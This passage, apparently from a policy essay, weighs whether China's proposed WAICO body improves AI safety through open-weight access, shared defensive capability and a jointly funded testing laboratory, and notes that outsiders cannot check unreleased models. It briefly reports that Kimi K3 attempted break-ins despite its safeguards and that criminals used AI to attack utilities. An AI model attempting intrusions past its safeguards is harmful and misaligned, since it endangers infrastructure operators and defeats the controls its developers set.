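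Supporters of China's offer could object that this separates safety from access too sharply. Blablová notes that WAICO treats AI safety and governance as a matter of sharing capabilities with states that lack them. According to Qing Yuan, criminals used AI in 2026 to automate attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities. A utility in Maputo without its own AI may be unable to find its weaknesses before an attacker does.

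Chinese developers also argue that open weights let security teams inspect a model, modify it and use it for defence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. And regulators learn more about a model by working with it than by reading about it.

Much of this is right. A safety regime that left most countries unable to defend themselves would be a poor one, and the American order in June cut off legitimate users along with any criminals. But attackers can download the same weights. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting break-ins, and Moonshot cannot withdraw a copy from a gang. The gang needs only one weakness, so the utility has to find and repair many, usually with few engineers.

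So access improves safety when it comes with the means to use it defensively, such as six months of training in network defence or early warning of flaws in widely used models. A free chatbot for a tourism ministry would not provide those means. Early warning would be a good first project for WAICO. Qing Yuan describes a single flaw in a widely used open model that harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026 because governments had no common rules for reporting such flaws.

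Access also does not restrain developers. A country could have the best models in every hospital and still be unable to stop a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco from training a system that nobody can control.

### Can members check the builders?

Sceptics of WAICO can object that a large membership means little if the members cannot examine what developers are doing. China is the only member with several leading developers, so the others would have to rely on its assurances. If Chinese officials told the Council that a new model was safe, members such as Togo and Dominica would have no way to verify the claim before voting on it.

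WAICO's members could test open-weight models themselves if they shared the cost of one laboratory, about 20 powerful chips and a small team. CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on rented cloud servers, using the public weights, and Inspect, the British testing software, is free. The laboratory could test models in Swahili or Portuguese, publish the results and advise ministries what not to buy. If 38 governments refused the same unsafe product, its developer would notice.

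A laboratory in Brasília or Nairobi would be more credible for safety testing than one in Shanghai. It could also test American models through their public services, though their developers could see its requests and withdraw access.

The objection is much stronger for models that developers have not released. A company may run its most dangerous system internally for months before anyone outside hears of it, and outsiders cannot learn what it is training next by downloading the models it has released. To check on this work, they need the developer's permission or an order from its government. Neither China nor the United States has offered developing countries a way to get either.
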